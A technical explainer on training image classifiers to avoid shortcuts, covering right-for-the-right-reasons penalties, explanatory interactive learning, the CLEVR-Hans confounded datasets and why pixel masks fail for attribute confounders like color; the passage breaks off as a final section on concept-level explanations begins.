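# Training penalties on concept-level explanations: telling a model which object attributes to ignore

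## What does it mean to train a model to be right for the right reasons?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that learns from labeled pictures to sort new ones into classes. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The network can use any regularity in the pictures that improves the match, even an accidental one, so it can answer correctly for a reason its makers would reject. One remedy is to compute an explanation for each answer, have a person mark what is wrong with the explanation, and retrain the network with a penalty on whatever the person marked. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2021) extended this remedy from regions of a picture to named attributes of objects, so that a person can give a correction such as "never focus on the color to make your decision".

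In their example, a computer draws scenes of simple solids that differ in position, shape, size, material and color. A scene belongs to the class if it contains a large cube and a large cylinder. In the training pictures, though, the large cube is always gray, so a network can classify them correctly by checking only for a large gray cube. That network may well wrongly reject a scene with a large red cube and a large cylinder.

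### Shortcuts and confounders

The confounder in this example is gray, an attribute linked to a class in the data set, by accident or by design. The shortcut is the cue based on it, "there is a gray cube", which predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the class definition.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey from Darmstadt, gives a more formal definition. Some input features are relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A correlation between the label and any other feature is spurious, however strong it is, and becomes a problem when a model bases its decisions on it. The survey's running example is a classifier that should tell landbirds from waterbirds but uses the background, since waterbirds mostly appear in front of water. If the task were to classify habitats, the background would be the relevant feature and the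 bird would be the distraction. The images alone don't determine which features are relevant, so somebody has to specify them.

(A warning for readers who know some statistics: in causal inference a confounder is a common cause of two variables, and the survey recommends keeping the word for that. Work on this problem mostly uses it in the looser sense, for the misleading attribute itself.)

Researchers also speak of "Clever Hans" behavior, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic for German audiences in the early twentieth century. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was reacting to small, involuntary movements by the questioner.

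The best-known machine counterpart is an image classifier examined in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). It was of an older, pre-neural type and had been trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. It scored very well on the test pictures, but it was relying on a source tag that appeared in a corner of about a fifth of the horse photographs. When the researchers cut the tag out, the classifier's score for "horse" fell sharply. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, its answer changed from "car" to "horse".

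A good test score can hide this shortcut because researchers usually split one pool of pictures into a training part and a test part. Any accidental pattern in the pool then appears in both parts, and the shortcut works as well in the test as it did in training. If every large cube in the test scenes is gray too, a network that checks for gray can get the same score as one that checks for shape and size.

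Test accuracy reveals a shortcut only when someone deliberately builds test data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) did this with handwritten digits by putting a small gray patch in a random corner of each image. The patch's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without patches, the network reached 98% accuracy on the training images and 96% on the test images. With them, it reached 99.6% in training and 55% in testing. The shortcut improved training accuracy, and it can also mislead anyone tuning the network, because accuracy on a held-out validation set is a poor guide when that set contains the same accidental correlation.

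Larger models have not solved the problem. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models that match images to text. One of their benchmarks asks for the type of a car, and in some pictures the background and a nearby object both suggest the wrong answer. They recorded each model's accuracy on the group of pictures it handled worst. Two models that were a tenth of a percentage point apart on ImageNet, the usual test of general recognition, scored 86.4% and 31.2%. The number of parameters had almost no correlation with this worst-group accuracy (0.05), but the size and curation of the training data did help. The results show that overall accuracy is still a bad way to find out whether a model uses a shortcut, though the largest model tested had 3.6 billion parameters, so the study doesn't settle what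 happens in much bigger systems.

### Explanations as something to train on

If we can't detect the shortcut from the score, we have to examine what a prediction is based on. In this literature, "explanation" means only a set of numbers, one for each input, that measure how much each input contributed to a particular prediction. For a picture, the inputs are pixels, and the numbers form a heat map.

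There are several ways to compute the scores. The input gradient takes the least computation and measures how much the output would change if one input changed slightly. A sampling method called LIME repeatedly perturbs pieces of the input and fits a simple model to the results. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a method that divides the network's output among the inputs so that the shares add up to that output.

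Ross and colleagues used explanations to distinguish models that are accurate from models that are "right for the right reasons", a phrase that became the field's slogan. A model is accurate if most of its predictions are correct. It is right for the right reasons only if the rules it has implicitly learned also generalize well and agree with what experts know about the problem. Being right for the right reasons is harder because it requires knowledge that the labels don't contain.

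They then used the explanation to train the model. Until then, an expert who saw a suspicious heat map could distrust the model but had little way to fix it. The input gradient depends smoothly on the network's internal numbers, so training can reduce it just as it reduces errors. For each training example, an annotator marks the inputs that should be irrelevant. Training then minimizes the usual error plus a penalty that grows with the size of the gradient at the marked inputs. To keep both terms low, the network has to learn to get the answer from other inputs.

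Some of the method's design choices carry over to later work. The method shrinks the scores of irrelevant inputs and leaves the relevant ones alone, because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant score should be. It penalizes the marked inputs instead of deleting them, because annotators are imprecise. An example without marks adds nothing to the penalty, so the annotator needn't go through the whole data set.

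One test used five-by-five images that could all be labeled correctly using either of two rules, one based on the corner pixels and the other on the middle of the top row. With ordinary training, the network learned the corner rule every time. With a penalty on the corners, it learned the other rule instead. This required about 1,000 annotated examples (5% of the data), or only 50 if every training batch included annotated ones. On the digits with gray patches, a penalty on the patches brought test accuracy back to the level reached with clean digits.

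The experiment by Ross and colleagues that is most relevant to later work used tables rather than images. They joined a table of flower measurements to a table of breast cancer measurements, so that the network could easily predict the label from the flower columns. Average test accuracy was 92%, and it fell to 81% when they removed the four flower columns from the test data. After they penalized those columns, accuracy was almost the same with and without them. The feedback amounted to "ignore these four columns in every row", which was easy to give because each column had a meaning. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that when single inputs mean nothing to a person, as with pixels, the explanation is hard to read and it is hard to specify which inputs to ignore.

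All of this assumes that the explanation describes the network's behavior faithfully. If it doesn't, a penalty can make the explanation look right without changing the behavior.

### The interactive loop

In those experiments the marks existed before training began. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, put a person into the process and called the result explanatory interactive learning, or XIL. They started from active learning, an established method in which an algorithm picks out unlabeled examples, typically ones the model is unsure about, and asks a person for the labels. XIL adds the explanation to that exchange. One round goes like this:

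1. Predict. The algorithm picks an example and the model assigns it a class.
2. Explain. An explanation method computes which parts of the example the prediction depended on, and the user gets to see both the prediction and the explanation.
3. Correct. The user supplies the right label if the prediction is wrong. If the prediction is right but rests on the wrong parts, the user marks those parts as irrelevant.
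4. Retrain. The model learns from the enlarged set of labels and corrections, and the next round begins, until the user is satisfied or the budget runs out.

The second half of step three is new. In active learning, a user who sees a correct prediction can only confirm it, which also confirms any shortcut behind it. The gray cube is an example, because the network correctly assigns the scene to the class.

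There is more than one way to carry out step four. Teso and Kersting made several copies of the example, scrambled the marked part in each, kept the label and added the copies to the training data. This teaches the model that the marked part has no bearing on the answer. They chose this method because it works with any model, but noted that constraining gradients, as Ross and colleagues did, might work better where possible. A later version of their system constrained gradients instead. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022), an overview of the field, reports that the switch shortened training and removed the need to store extra examples.

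In practice, the model is retrained after a batch of corrections rather than after every picture. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, describe the loop as alternating between a debugging session, in which the user goes through the batch, and an update step that uses all the feedback at once. Many "interactive" studies, as Teso and colleagues point out, simulate the user with a program that supplies the corrections an ideal person would give.

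### From regions to attributes

When the loop is run on the scene with the large gray cube and the large cylinder, the network gives the right answer and the heat map highlights the cube. The user knows that something is off, but can only correct the network with a mask that marks where it should not look. The cube is half of what defines the class, so the network should look at it but ignore its color. Teso and colleagues make the same point with a heat map that highlights a red sports car. The map is the same whether the prediction depends on there being a car, on its being a sports car, or on its being red.

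The user would like to say "do not use this attribute", but a mask only covers a region of one picture, and in the next picture the cube is somewhere else. A statement about color can apply to one picture, every picture of a class or the entire data set. But it can only constrain a model that has an internal quantity for color, separate from those for shape and size.

Such quantities are called concepts, which Gupta and Narayanan (2024), in *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement*, describe as units that humans can understand. An object attribute is a concept that belongs to one object, such as the gray color of a cube or the large size of a cylinder. A concept-based model works in two stages. The first turns the raw image into values for a set of concepts, and the second predicts the class from those values alone. Every input to the second stage therefore has a name,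 as with the flower columns. An explanation of that stage scores each concept, whereas an ordinary heat map scores each pixel.

A neuro-symbolic model combines a neural network, which is good at handling raw data such as pixels, with a symbolic description that a separate part of the system reasons over. Teso and colleagues acknowledge that the line between neuro-symbolic and concept-based models is blurry. In Stammer and colleagues' model, the first part lists the objects and their attributes, and the second part predicts the class from that list. Both parts are neural networks, so "symbolic" refers to the list, not to reasoning by explicit logical rules. The list has separate entries for "gray" and "cube", so a user can object to one and keep the other.

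Stefano Teso let users correct a model at the level of concepts before Stammer and colleagues did. His 2019 paper, *Toward Faithful Explanatory Active Learning with Self-explainable Neural Nets*, applied XIL to self-explaining neural networks, which compute a handful of concepts from the input and add them up with weights to get the score for a class. The weights serve as the explanation. According to the 2022 overview, users could adjust those weights, and a training term could handle corrections that were incomplete or less than ideal. The method's main restriction, according to the overview, is that it takes the concepts as given and fixed. The gray cube poses a further difficulty, because a single list of concepts for a whole scene can show that it contains something gray, something large and a cube without showing whether the cube is the gray thing.

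## How do the CLEVR-Hans image sets hide a shortcut?

To test a correction such as "ignore gray", researchers need pictures for which they know both the true class rule and the misleading attribute. They also need to be able to change that attribute without changing anything else. Photographs seldom allow either, so Stammer and colleagues generated their pictures with the program that produced an earlier data set, CLEVR.

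### CLEVR scenes

Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) published *CLEVR*, a set of 100,000 computer-drawn scenes with almost a million questions about them, such as "How many objects are either small cylinders or metal things?" They wanted to know whether question-answering systems reason about a picture or only exploit patterns in the data. They chose the name, which sounds like "clever", as a reference to the horse Hans.

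Every object in a CLEVR scene is a cube, a sphere or a cylinder. It is small or large, made of shiny metal or matte rubber, and has one of eight colors, which makes 96 kinds of object. A program picks three to ten objects at random, gives each a position on the ground and renders the scene. It ensures that no two objects intersect and that each is at least partly visible. Because the program renders each image from a list of objects, every image comes with a complete and correct description, including each object's position. Spatial words are also defined exactly. For example, one object is in front of another if it is nearer to the camera along the direction of view, measured on the ground.

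Johnson and colleagues warned against making a high CLEVR score the goal, because someone could hand-build a system for CLEVR's simple scenes that would fail everywhere else. The warning applies equally to data sets derived from CLEVR.

### The class rules

Johnson and colleagues had tried to keep accidental patterns out of their data, but Stammer and colleagues used the same program to add patterns deliberately. They replaced the questions with classes, each defined by a rule about the objects in the scene. CLEVR-Hans3 has three classes, and CLEVR-Hans7 has those three plus four more. Each class has 3,000 training, 750 validation and 750 test images, so the sets contain 13,500 and 31,500 images in total.

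| Class in CLEVR-Hans3 | Class in CLEVR-Hans7 | True rule | Confounder in training and validation images | What changes in the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A large cube and a large cylinder | The large cube is always gray | The cube's color is random |
| 2 | 2 | A small sphere and a small metal cube | The small sphere is always metal | The sphere is metal or rubber |
| – | 3 | A cyan object in front of two red objects | The cyan object is always a small cube | The cyan object has any shape and size |
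| – | 4 | At least five small objects, including a green, a brown and a purple one | None | Nothing |
| – | 5 | Three spheres in the left half; in 10% of images, also three metal cylinders in the right half | Unclear (see below) | Nothing |
| – | 6 | Three metal cylinders in the right half | None described | Nothing |
| 3 | 7 | A large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | None | Nothing |

According to the instructions that Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting provide with the images, the program reads the confounded rules for training and validation from one file and the true rules for the test from another. The written description of class 3 is slightly inconsistent. It calls the cyan object "small" in the rule but allows any size in the test images, so size must be part of the confounder.

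The number of confounded classes in CLEVR-Hans7 is unclear. Stammer and colleagues say there are four, and they list four types of correction for the data set when they compare it with others. But they describe only the first three classes as having an attribute that stays constant in training and varies in the test. They say that classes 4 and 7 have no confounder, so the fourth confounded class would have to be 5 or 6.

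Class 5 is the more likely candidate. One in ten of its images also contains three metal cylinders on the right, which is the complete rule for class 6. These images are an exception to the data set's general condition that no image may satisfy two complete rules. About 3,300 training images therefore have the three cylinders, and 3,000 of them belong to class 6. A model that relies on the cylinders alone will mislabel the other 300. That is a kind of shortcut, but the proportions are the same in all three splits. The model would mislabel 75 of the 5,250 validation images and 75 of the 5,250 test images for this reason, so comparing the two scores would not reveal the shortcut. For the purpose of that comparison, CLEVR-Hans7 has three confounded classes.

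### Why the labels cannot correct the model

In class 1, the narrow rule "a large gray cube and a large cylinder" fits the training labels at least as well as the true rule does.

Other benchmarks are easier for correction methods. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares these methods on two-class sets in which a few images break the pattern. These exceptions make up 1% of the data in each class, or eight images per class in a training set of 800. A correction method can use even these few exceptions, but the confounded classes of CLEVR-Hans contain none.

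A cruder shortcut, "any large gray cube", is less reliable. The condition on the images rules out only complete combinations, so a large gray cube can appear in a class 2 or 3 scene that has no large cylinder. About one random object in 48 is a large gray cube. This has more chances to happen in CLEVR-Hans7, which has 18,000 training images outside class 1, than in CLEVR-Hans3, which has 6,000. Stammer and colleagues suggest that gray therefore carries less weight in the larger set, which would explain why all their models did better on class 1 there, even though the set has more complicated rules.

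### Comparing two accuracies

The validation and test images come from the same program and differ only in the confounder, and the model has trained on neither. Ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training images, would therefore lower both scores. If a model does well on the validation images and much worse on the test images, Stammer and colleagues consider it fair to assume that it relies on the confounder.

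Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Concept Verifier*, report the difference as a measure of its own, the validation-test gap:

gap = accuracy on confounded validation images − accuracy on non-confounded test images

A smaller gap between validation and test accuracy is better, but its size depends on the data set as well as the model. The test images randomize the confounder rather than remove it, so some large cubes are still gray by chance. Suppose a model labels every validation image correctly but recognizes the confounded classes only when the confounder is present. If all eight colors are equally common in the test images, the model gets one in eight images of class 1 right. It gets half of class 2 right, because half of the small spheres are still metal, and all of class 3, which has no confounder. Its test accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3 is then about 54%, a gap of about 46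 points.

The same calculation for CLEVR-Hans7 gives a gap of about 32 points, because four of the seven classes do not change. A ten-point gap is therefore about a fifth of the gap that full reliance on the confounders would produce on CLEVR-Hans3, but about a third on CLEVR-Hans7. Comparing a model's raw gaps on the two sets can understate its reliance on shortcuts in CLEVR-Hans7.

The gap also doesn't show which attribute caused the drop, which takes at least the accuracy for each class to work out. Stammer and colleagues found that an ordinary image network classified 97% of the class 2 test images correctly but only 12% of class 1, almost exactly the one in eight expected of a model that recognizes the class only when the cube is gray. The network's gap on CLEVR-Hans3 therefore came almost entirely from color, and the metal sphere hardly mattered. Even the accuracy for each class may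 not isolate the attribute. In class 3 of CLEVR-Hans7, the cyan object changes both shape and size in the test images, so a low score could come from either.

A small gap between validation and test accuracy can also come from a model that has learned very little. In *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (2025), de Olim Gaul, Gould and colleagues trained a standard image network on six of the seven classes of CLEVR-Hans7. It reached 31% on the validation images and 29% on the test images. Guessing would give about 17%. The gap was under two points, but this doesn't show that the model classifies images for the right reasons, because it got most images wrong in both sets. The gap is informative only when validation accuracy is high.

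Some errors have nothing to do with the confounder. *Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoning* (2021) presents a system that receives the true class rules as a logic program, so it cannot learn to rely on gray. Its validation and test accuracy were almost equal on both data sets, but it still mislabeled 6 to 8% of the images in CLEVR-Hans7. Those errors must come from something else, such as a misread object or a misjudged position. A model that learns its own rules can make the same errors, so a test score well below 100% is not enough to conclude that the model uses a shortcut.

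### Later variants

Several later papers use altered versions of CLEVR-Hans, so interpreting a score requires knowing which version was used. Turan and colleagues mixed images without the shortcut into the training and validation data at rates of 1%, 5% and 20%. This makes it possible to measure how many such exceptions a model needs in order to avoid relying on the shortcut.

They also report results on "non-confounded" versions, in which the attributes have the same distribution in every split. Gray can still mark class 1 in these versions, but if it does so in the test images too, it works as part of the class definition. *Neural Concept Binder* (2024), which introduces a method for learning concepts from unlabeled images, makes this explicit in a simpler variant where a single object decides the class. It gives the true rules as a large gray cube, a small metal cube and a large blue sphere,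 so a model is right to use gray there. High accuracy on a non-confounded version is evidence that a model can learn the rules, but it doesn't show whether the model would avoid a shortcut.

De Olim Gaul's group left out class 3 of CLEVR-Hans7 because their method would have needed too many combinations of features to handle relative positions. Class 3 is one of the three classes whose confounder changes in the test, so the group's gaps aren't comparable with those on the full set.

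Models for CLEVR-Hans can learn attributes such as "gray" and "cube" from complete annotations. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) points out that this hides what would happen without the annotations, when a model may reach correct labels using concepts that do not mean what their names suggest. The suite includes CLE4EVR, a simplified relative of CLEVR-Hans, in which researchers can easily check whether a model can do this.

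### Where the confounder sits in the image

CLEVR-Hans also differs from most earlier confounded data sets in where the misleading cue appears. In Decoy-MNIST, the set of digits with gray corner patches that Ross and colleagues used, the confounder is spatially separate from the true feature, so someone could cover every patch without touching a digit.

In ColorMNIST, another set of handwritten digits, each digit has its own color in the training images, and the test images shuffle or invert the colors. The confounder is inseparable because it lies on the strokes of the digit, so covering the color would also cover the shape. The gray of the large cube and the metal of the small sphere in CLEVR-Hans are inseparable in the same way. Stammer and colleagues compared their sets with five earlier ones, including collections of plant and skin cancer images, and found that only ColorMNIST among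 the earlier sets had an inseparable confounder.

ColorMNIST is the easier case because each image contains one object and a single instruction, "ignore color", is correct for all ten digits. In CLEVR-Hans the right instruction depends on the class. "Ignore gray" is safe for every class, since no true rule mentions gray, but "ignore metal" would remove part of the true rule for class 2 along with the shortcut. In that class the cube has to be metal, while the sphere's material is the confounder. De Olim Gaul and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they looked for features that their method could discard. A correction for class 2 has to refer specifically to the material of the small sphere.

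## Why does feedback on pixels fail when the shortcut is an object's color?

A user who draws a mask over an image can only mark regions. That is enough when the shortcut occupies a region of its own, and early results on such data were very good.

### Where masks work

Teso and Kersting tested corrections on Fashion-MNIST, a data set of 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes. As Ross and colleagues had done with digits, they put in a random corner of each picture a patch whose shade revealed the class only in training. A simple network trained without corrections got 48% of the test pictures right. Adding one copy of each training picture, with the patch's pixels randomized, raised this to 82%. With more copies, accuracy passed the 85% achieved with a penalty on input gradients.

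*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared six XIL methods on data of this kind. On digits with patches, an uncorrected network reached 78.9% test accuracy, and all six methods raised it above 96%. The gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues reached 98.8%, the same as a network trained on digits without patches. On the clothing pictures, it raised accuracy from 58.3% to 89.4%, again matching a network trained on clean data. The gradient penalty needed masks for only a few dozen images, and on the digits, masks that covered just the top half of the patch worked almost as well as complete ones.

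Feedback on pixels can fail even when the shortcut occupies its own region of the image. None of the six methods improved accuracy on photographs of skin lesions, where the known confounder is a colored patch next to the lesion. After penalizing the patches, Friedrich and colleagues noticed that the network was using the dark corners of some photographs, so the data probably contained more than one shortcut.

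### Shape and color share the same pixels

A mask selects positions in the image, and the gray cube's shape and color occupy the same positions, so no mask can block the color without also blocking the shape. Restricting the network to the cube's outline doesn't help, because the pixels along the edge are gray too.

This is easy to check with images of three by three pixels, all black except for one bar. The bar fills the middle row in one class and the middle column in the other. Every horizontal bar in the training images is red and every vertical bar is blue, and the colors are swapped in the test images. The user wants the network to classify images by the bar's direction.

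None of the 512 possible masks on nine pixels rules out the color shortcut while leaving the bar's direction available to the model. The center pixel is lit in both classes and the corners in neither, so the direction shows only in the other four pixels, at the middle of each side. If the user marks all four as off limits, the mask removes the true feature but keeps the shortcut, because the only informative pixel left is the center, which differs between the classes only in color.

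Now suppose the user leaves at least one of the four pixels available, say the left one. In training, this pixel is red for horizontal bars and black for vertical ones. The network can learn to check whether the pixel is lit or whether it is red, and both checks label every training image correctly. In the test, the first check still works, but the second misses every horizontal bar. The same mask allows both checks, so it can't steer the network toward either one. Drawing a new mask for each image doesn't help, because the network can check any available pixel for light or for red light.

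### ColorMNIST

Stammer and colleagues showed the problem on a real network using the colored digits of ColorMNIST. The network scored 100% on the training images and 23% on the test images, where the link between color and digit no longer held. One zero that it classified as a nine had the color that all nines had in training. The heat map highlighted the zero itself, which is where a person would want the network to look, so a user could not have improved the map by moving its focus. Someone who didn't know how the training images were colored could not have worked out from the map why the answer was wrong.

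That experiment shows a misleading explanation but doesn't test a correction. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) had already tested corrections by applying the same penalties to digits with corner patches and to colored digits. This is the cleanest comparison between a confounder that is spatially separate from the digit and one that isn't.

| Training | Test accuracy with corner patches | Test accuracy with inverted colors |
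|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 60.1% | 0.2% |
| Penalty on input gradients | 99.0% | 0.2% |
| Penalty on expected gradients | 97.8% | 10.0% |
| Penalty on contextual decomposition | 97.2% | 31.0% |

(Expected gradients average the gradient over many reference images. Guessing gives 10%. The uncorrected network does worse than that on the inverted colors because the color now consistently points to a wrong digit.)

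All three penalties worked on the patches, but the input-gradient penalty had no effect on the colored digits. The expected-gradients penalty raised accuracy there only to chance, and only when it was so strong that the network gave the same answer for every image.

Contextual decomposition did better because it let the penalty distinguish single pixels from groups instead of relying on position. The method splits the network's output into the part due to a chosen group of pixels and the part due to everything else. Rieger and colleagues reasoned that a single pixel can show only a color, whereas a shape takes several pixels, so they penalized the contribution of single pixels and left groups alone. This approach depends on a fact about this particular task, and the network still classified only 31% of the digits correctly. There is also some doubt about the method itself, because when Friedrich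 and colleagues tested it on the digits with patches, using arbitrary masks that covered neither the digit nor the patch, accuracy rose by 17.8 points, nearly as much as the 18.2 points with correct masks.

### Training on Grad-CAM maps

For CLEVR-Hans, Stammer and colleagues trained an ordinary image network with masks marking the right objects. They trained on explanations from Grad-CAM, a method that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) developed for convolutional networks. These networks slide many small pattern detectors across an image. Each produces a feature map, a coarse grid that records how strongly its pattern is present at each place. Grad-CAM combines the feature maps of a late layer into one heat map.

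It first gives each feature map a weight, which is the average effect that a small increase in the map would have on the score for the class:

w_k = average over all places (i, j) of ∂(class score) / ∂A_k(i, j)

Here A_k is the k-th feature map. It then adds up the weighted maps at each place and sets negative totals to zero:

heat(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k w_k · A_k(i, j))

The sum over k combines the
contributions of color and shape into one number. For example, one feature map might respond to the corners of cubes and another to gray surfaces, both with the value 1 where the gray cube stands. (Real networks rarely separate attributes so neatly.) One network gives the corner map a weight of 0.9 and the gray map 0.1, and a second network reverses these weights. The first relies mostly on shape and the second mostly on color, but the heat at the cube is 1 for both.

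The grid is also coarse, 14 by 14 in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used as examples. Stammer and colleagues started from a standard ResNet34 and shrank the CLEVR-Hans images to 128 by 128 pixels, which gives a final grid of four by four. They found this too coarse and removed the last block of layers to get a grid of eight by eight.

To simulate a user, they took the exact outlines of the objects that matter for each class and scaled these masks down to the size of the heat map. The penalty was the squared difference between the two:

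penalty = λ · (1/N) · Σ_images Σ_places (mask − heat)²

N is the number of images, and λ, set to 10, weights the penalty relative to ordinary classification errors. The mask is 1 on the relevant objects and 0 elsewhere, so it marks where the network should look, whereas the masks of Ross and colleagues mark where it should not. The idea comes from *Taking a HINT* (2019), which used maps of human attention to train models that answer questions about pictures.

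In the example with the two networks, the mask and both heat maps have the value 1 at the cube. The penalty there is therefore zero for both networks, so it does not steer training toward the one that relies on shape.

### What happened on CLEVR-Hans

On CLEVR-Hans3, the masks did what they were supposed to do to the heat maps. After training with them, the maps clearly picked out the relevant objects, where the earlier maps had been vague. Test accuracy barely moved, from 70.34% to 70.77%, averaged over five runs. Accuracy on the confounded validation images was above 99% both times. (With corrections to attributes in place of masks, the neuro-symbolic model reached 91% on the same test.)

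Before the feedback, the network recognized 12% of the test images in class 1, about as few as it would by relying on gray alone. Stammer and colleagues report that the figure was still 12% after the feedback, with 72% of the class assigned to class 2. The small overall gain came from class 2, which the network already handled well.

On CLEVR-Hans7, the same kind of feedback raised test accuracy from 84.50% to 89.26%, so masks over the right objects can help. Nearly all of the improvement was in class 1, where the network recognized 73% of the test images, up from 43%. Accuracy on the other six classes changed by at most three points, and it fell slightly on class 3, which has a confounded shape and size.

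Stammer and colleagues say CLEVR-Hans7 is easier because it has more large gray cubes outside class 1. This explains the better starting point but doesn't directly explain the effect of the masks. The masks may have led the network to rely more on the large cylinder, which is the other half of the class rule and has no confounder. A network that gives the cylinder more weight will recognize more images in which the cube isn't gray, even if it has learned nothing about ignoring color. Nobody has tested this on CLEVR-Hans7, and if it is right, it is unclear why the same thing didn't happen on CLEVR-Hans3.

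Gains of this kind can appear even when a model is trained to look at the wrong parts of a picture. *Taking a HINT* reported a 5% improvement in answering questions about pictures after adding human attention maps for 1.5% of the data. The test was designed so that a model could no longer guess the answer from the wording of the question. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the experiment with deliberately bad maps. A model without any maps scored 40.1%. With human maps it scored 48.2%, with maps of irrelevant regions 48.0%, and with random maps 48.1%. The choice of regions made no difference; the model improved because the added penalty interfered with training, so it learned the misleading pattern less well.

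Stammer and colleagues didn't train with random masks, so we can't rule out the same effect on CLEVR-Hans7. But it would probably have lowered accuracy on data where the misleading pattern still held. In the experiments of Shrestha and colleagues, accuracy on the training data fell from 84% to about 74%, and the models also did worse on a data set whose test set kept the misleading pattern. On CLEVR-Hans7, accuracy on the confounded validation images stayed at 96.1%. I would not expect a mere disturbance of training to add 30 points to a single class without changing that accuracy.

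### Is the mask at fault, or the method?

The CLEVR-Hans3 result alone doesn't show that pixel feedback fails because a mask can't separate an object's color from the object. Stammer and colleagues tried only one pixel penalty on CLEVR-Hans, based on one coarse kind of heat map, and that penalty has also failed where a mask can separate the shortcut perfectly. When Friedrich and colleagues tested it on clothing pictures with corner patches, accuracy was 58.2%, against 58.3% without any correction. They suspect that rewarding a network for using the right region isn't enough to stop it from using the wrong one. The coarse heat maps also seem to lower accuracy, since a penalty on the patches reached 89.4% with input gradients but only 78.6% with Grad-CAM.

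The comparison by Rieger and colleagues is better evidence because the same penalties succeeded on the patches and failed on the colors. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, found a similar result with brightness as the confounder. They brightened the hand X-rays of one class in a bone-age prediction task. Brightness affects every pixel, so the only correct mask covers the whole image, including the bones. When they tested three networks with every image brightened, the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues left one network's score at 49.8% and raised the others' by two and five points.

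Dreyer and colleagues also tried a penalty that needs no mask. They compared the network's internal activations on images with and without the added brightness to find a direction in activation space that represents "brighter", then penalized the network for sensitivity to changes along that direction. This penalty works much like the earlier one, but it targets a property of the image instead of a set of places. Accuracy on the brightened images rose by 26 to 28 points, to 77.7% for the first network.

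Their other results are less clear-cut. They hid a message in the lowest bits of the pixel values of skin images, which also affects the whole picture. The mask-based penalty gained four to eight points there, about as much as it gained on photographs with a timestamp printed in one spot (six points). A mask over the whole image can evidently help a little, perhaps by making the network less sensitive in general.

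### Penalizing the color channels

A color image stores three numbers for each pixel, one for each color channel (red, green and blue). Input gradients give each number its own score, so a user could in principle mark channels as well as positions. Stammer and colleagues call this "non-trivial and inconvenient". A pixel is gray when its three numbers are about equal, so no single channel corresponds to gray, and the same numbers also show where the cube's edges are. Penalizing one channel leaves the color visible in the other two, and penalizing all three is the same as masking the pixel.

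A more promising version penalizes differences between the color channels. A network that responds only to overall brightness treats red, green and blue alike, so pushing the three scores together should make a network less dependent on color. Rieger and colleagues tried this on ColorMNIST with expected gradients, on the advice of the method's developers, but it did no better than guessing.

Converting the images to a single channel before training is a much simpler solution for ColorMNIST. It works because a digit's class never depends on its color. In CLEVR-Hans3, however, one class depends on a blue sphere and a yellow one, so removing color from every image would remove part of that class's rule along with the gray shortcut. For the small metal sphere, there is no channel to remove, because metal appears as highlights and reflections spread over many pixels.

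### Correcting with pictures

A more serious objection is that recolored images could remove the shortcut. If the training data contained the same scenes with the large cube in red, blue and green, and with the same labels, gray would no longer predict the class. An ordinary network could then learn to ignore the cube's color from pixels alone, without a mask or a list of attributes.

The counterexamples are difficult to make. Teso and Kersting made theirs by filling the part the user had marked with random values, an alternative value, or the same part of another image from the same class. None of these works automatically for the cube. Random pixels would destroy the cube and make the label wrong, and a cube from another image of the class would also be gray. Somebody has to change the color and keep the shape, which is easy with the program that draws CLEVR scenes but requires knowing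 that color is the problem. With photographs, it also requires a good image editor.

Image generators have since made this far more practical. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) uses a generator to alter each image just enough to change a trained classifier's answer. A teacher, who can be a person, compares the two images and judges whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, the classifier must have reacted to something irrelevant, and the altered image is added to the training data with its original label. The teacher doesn't have to mark a region or know what the confounder is.

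One test by Bender and colleagues, which comes close to the problem of the gray cube, is to tell two stages of egg follicles apart in microscope images of rat ovaries. The stages differ in the layers of cells around the egg, but follicles in the later stage are usually also larger, and size, like color, is a property of the object itself. The method raised accuracy, averaged over four groups (the two classes with and without the confounder), from 65.9% to 83.9%. On images of tissue that may contain cancer, where the confounder was each hospital's staining and scanner, accuracy rose from 55.3% to 78.7%. In further tests on simpler data, the method still worked when no training image broke the misleading pattern, which is also the situation in the confounded classes of CLEVR-Hans.

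The method depends heavily on its generator and its teacher. With three older generators, accuracy on the tissue images did not improve. In most of the experiments, the teacher was a second network trained on data from which the researchers had removed the artificial correlation. Someone with a real confounded data set usually has no such network. A human teacher also improved the classifier in a smaller test, but Bender and colleagues acknowledge that judging thousands of image pairs by hand is impractical.

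An ordinary network can unlearn a shortcut that is inseparable from the object, such as its color, if the correction consists of new images. Spatial masks fail because they can't mark one attribute of an object without marking the others. Counterexamples avoid this problem, but they correct the model one image at a time. For a user to say "ignore gray" once and have it apply everywhere, gray must be a separate input to the part of the model that makes the decision.

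## How does the model explain a decision in terms of objects and attributes?

Stammer and colleagues' model turns an image into a table of objects and attributes, then predicts the class from that table. To explain the prediction, it scores the entries of the table and uses the scores to find the matching places in the image.

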